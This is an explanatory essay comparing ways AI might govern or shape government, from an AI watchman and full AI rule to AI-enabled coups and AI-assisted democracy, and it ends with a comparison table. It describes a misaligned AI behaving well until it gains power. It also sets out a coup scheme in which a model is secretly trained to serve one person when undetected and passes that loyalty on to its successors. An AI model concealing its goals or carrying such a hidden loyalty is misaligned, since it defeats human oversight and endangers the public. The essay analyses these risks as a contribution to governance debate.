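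The designers of an AI watchman would have to decide whom it protects. A watchman that defended governments against attack would stop a rebellion against a dictator as well as a foreign invasion. One that defended individuals against violence would have to stop the dictator's police, and he would probably soon lose power. Autocrats would welcome the version that protects governments and oppose the other. A treaty that both democracies and autocracies had to sign would therefore probably create the version that protects governments, which would be bad for people living under dictators.

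With so few duties, the AI would have fewer chances to make a mistake than a full government. But an AI that can stop any army can do much else, and only its own values would keep it to its duties. An off-switch would help if the AI went wrong, but it would also be an obvious target for anyone planning a war. One compromise is a switch that works only when, say, two-thirds of the world's governments use it together. This would be very hard for one aggressor to capture, but slow to use in an emergency.

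### Full AI rule and *AI 2040*

Under full AI rule, an AI makes the laws and commands all force, and people can change its decisions only if it lets them. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this form. Alexander sets the condition that people must first satisfy themselves that the AI is fully aligned, which Teslo doubts they could ever do.

One reason for doubt is that all the evidence would come from a time when people could still switch the AI off. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could behave well until it had power, so its record might look exactly like an aligned AI's. Researchers would need to examine how it reasoned as well as what it did. Alexander could answer that human leaders are also on their best behaviour before they take office, but voters can usually remove a leader who governs badly.

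Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, rejects the idea of a fully aligned ruler. He argues that every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so none of them can be perfectly aligned even with itself. A permanent peace between those wills would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist. This is a good argument against treating "what humanity wants" as a single instruction, but it is less clearly an argument against AI rule, because every government has losers. However, people who lose an election can try again at the next one, while under full AI rule they would have to wait for the AI to change its decision.

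Teslo considers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario subtitled "Plan A", the most concrete account of a handover. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it the least bad plan it knows of. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project also includes a more cautious option, Plan S, which one commenter describes as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. A reply on the project's behalf concedes that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

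The world becomes much richer during the delay. World output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, according to a footnote that one reader quotes. A "Citizen's Dividend" helps spread the gains, so the average person's wealth grows by a similar factor. Any handover would come after a decade in which AI had made nearly everyone rich. Researchers would have had ten more years to study alignment, but people might find it hard to refuse a handover when AI was paying them.

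*AI 2040* also shows that a deliberate route would require a democracy and an autocracy to agree to hold back for ten years, while each suspected the other of cheating. Without such a deal, a failing autocrat might gamble on full AI rule because he had little to lose. A democracy could drift into AI rule, but openly choosing it would require the agreement of many people who expected to lose power.

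A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that the plan assumes too much about politicians, because it requires American leaders to accept the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028 and link it to their policy on China. The reader adds that the plan leaves out the possibility that the US government might take over the AI companies. In that case, a president could gain control of the most capable AI years before anyone had agreed how to share it.

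### Dictatorship by whoever controls the AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company could seize power with AI in place of human supporters. The simplest way is to build AI soldiers and officials that obey one leader. A small group could also succeed if it had access to better AI systems for hacking, planning and designing weapons than anyone else.

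The coup could begin years earlier with a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have a few engineers train a model that works normally but serves his interests whenever it can do so undetected. The model could then help build its successors and give them the same loyalty. If the army later bought one of them to run its drones, the drones would obey him over the generals, who would not find out until he gave an order.

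The winner would make the law and command an army that never refused orders, so he would have little reason to share power, and almost nobody could remove him. Even his death might not end the regime, because he could tell the AI to keep enforcing his laws or to obey his chosen heir. If the AI misled him, few people would be left who could tell him.

Autocrats are closer to this form because they already control the army and the courts. But an elected president also has lawful command of the army and could replace its soldiers with AI without seeming to plan a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, independent auditors to look for secret loyalties, and governments to avoid military AI controlled by one person. To refuse, an AI would have to recognise a coup, which takes some of the judgement Alexander wants in his soldiers. Preventing a dictatorship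 may therefore require trusting AI with a little power of its own.

### A world government that begins as an AI project

Forethought researchers have suggested that a world government could grow out of the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a person. The project's home country could come to dominate through economic growth, without conquering anyone. If it started with 25% of world output and grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce about 69% of world output after five years and more than 90% after nine. Other governments would still exist, but they would depend on its technology and couldn't defend themselves against its weapons.

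The project's internal rules would then matter as much as a constitution, even if its founders had written them to manage engineers and budgets. William MacAskill and Hadshar have proposed Intelsat as a model. The United States and other countries founded this satellite organisation in 1964, with the United States initially holding about 61%. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, so the leading country gave up majority control of an important technology. The United States was risking much less than a country that gave up control of an AI project would, because satellites that carried telephone calls couldn't defeat an army.

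Amodei suggested something similar for AI in a CBS interview that Obsolete quotes. He said that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could. He would prefer oversight or "some kind of joint governance" by several democratically elected governments, which he said would take years to set up. Voters in those countries could slowly change the joint project's direction by electing different governments, but people elsewhere would be subject to it without having a vote.

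Leaving China out would give it a reason to race ahead or sabotage the project, but including it would give some of the votes to a government that its own people can't remove. Either way, a serious mistake by the AI could affect every country at once, and no separate country would be left to show that another policy worked better.

### Democracy with AI assistance

People might also keep their present institutions and use AI to make them work better. Elected politicians would still make the law and human officials would command the army, while AI would gather evidence, suggest compromises and monitor other AI systems. Amodei argued for this use of AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, according to the November statement that Mowshowitz quotes. The Habermas Machine already does something similar in small groups. Politicians could reject the AI's advice when it is wrong, and voters could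 remove politicians for their own mistakes.

Existing democracies could reach this form most easily because they only have to stay democratic, though that may be hard. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon says that embracing AI has been the best predictor of organisations' success over recent decades, and that they all end up handing more of themselves over to it, whatever their original goal. A ministry that gives a little more work to AI each year because its neighbours do could end up under AI rule without having chosen it.

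Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks people can keep control if they use AI to monitor AI and make sure aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but says that it depends on a limit on how fast AI improves and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Barak himself says people will quickly lose control on the current path.

### The 2026 dispute over handover

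Teslo objects to handover mainly because it would end self-determination even if it went well. People would live in comfort in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She quotes an AI developer at a large company who sees no other outcome once superintelligence exists. He doesn't prefer this outcome, but he thinks it is much better than everyone dying.

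The Blue Rose poll suggests that most Americans share her dislike of AI rule. Her objection applies most strongly to full AI rule and less to Alexander's milder forms. An AI president would need voters' consent and could lose it four years later, and citizens could override their own AI representatives at any time. Someone worried only about self-determination might accept either for a trial period, as long as people could really end it.

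Alexandr Wang of Meta, who also rejects a handover, says it is hard to imagine humans controlling an AI that can keep improving itself without restrictions, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic CEO 否認要 AI 接管人類意志 批同行自動化路線無異* (2026). That is an argument for restricting self-improvement, and Amodei agrees that limits may be necessary. In the same report, Altman says it would be hard to persuade people to give up all their autonomy and control, even for a cure for cancer.

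The executives therefore agree more than they appear to. Amodei accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports. But his own company is also automating quickly. Its stock-market filing states that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to unwire.hk. A company whose staff no longer wrote its software would find it harder to stop relying on the AI that did, although writing code is not the same as governing.

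Mowshowitz argues that critics of handover have no stable alternative except not building superintelligence. He says most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, and that the companies talk vaguely about democracy because they have no better solution.

Most critics have said more about what they oppose than about how to prevent it. Stability is only good if the arrangement is good. Full AI rule might last longer than any other form of government because nobody could undo it, but a mistake in its design would last just as long. AI-assisted democracy might survive for only twenty years, but people could use that time to learn more about alignment and find something better.

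Every country capable of building superintelligence would also have to keep its promise not to, even as computers became cheaper and researchers found more efficient methods. A commenter on *AI 2040* warns the AI Futures Project that someone could discover an algorithm good enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres wouldn't prevent this. The commenter also wants to restrict the publication of AI research, but the reply is that this would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

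The two accounts of what people at Anthropic believe could both be accurate, because Axios's sources described a view they said was common inside the company, while Amodei denied holding it himself. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research there, has also disavowed the "silent consensus" that Dean Ball describes.

Amodei's earlier remarks are mixed. According to Axios's follow-up story, republished by Ya Libnan, he has spoken for years about areas where people should step back. He has also said that people will often want to keep control even where an AI would decide better. In February he said he would want AI to handle situations that put lives or safety at risk, and in late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would become leaders and give people instructions, as unwire.hk reports. His prediction doesn't show that he wants this to happen, and handling emergencies is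 narrower than governing. Still, critics can reasonably ask where he would draw the line, since wars and epidemics also put lives at risk.

Amodei often describes to staff a future in which AI companies have the power of nation-states, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*. Companies, rather than an AI, would hold that power, so this future is closer to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenario than to a handover. Amodei says he has publicly warned against AI companies usurping power.

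An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, according to NDTV Profit. Training is better evidence than a chief executive's beliefs because outsiders can test how the model behaves, but it can't show what Anthropic would do with a much more capable system that nobody could supervise properly.

### The forms compared

The table describes each form as its designers intend it to work. The last column is a judgement based on who would have to give up power.

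| Form | Who makes law | Who commands force | How people remove the ruler | If the AI is wrong | Easier for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI army loyal to the constitution | Elected politicians | Politicians, within the constitution | Elections | It may disobey or depose a lawful government | Democracy |
| Elected AI president | Legislature | The AI | Elections or impeachment | A human deputy takes over | Democracy |
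| Personal AI representatives | Citizens' AIs | Officials or AI soldiers | Each citizen overrides or replaces her own | A shared flaw sways many votes | Democracy |
| AI night watchman | Human governments | The AI | A joint off-switch, if one exists | Few others could stop it | Depends on whom it protects |
| Full AI rule | The AI | The AI | Only if the AI allows it | People can't correct it | A failing autocracy |
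| Dictatorship through AI | The dictator | The dictator | Almost no way | He acts on bad advice | Autocracy |
| World government from an AGI project | The project's members | The project | Member governments vote | Every country suffers | The project's host |
| AI-assisted democracy | Elected politicians | Human officials | Elections | Politicians reject the advice | Democracy |
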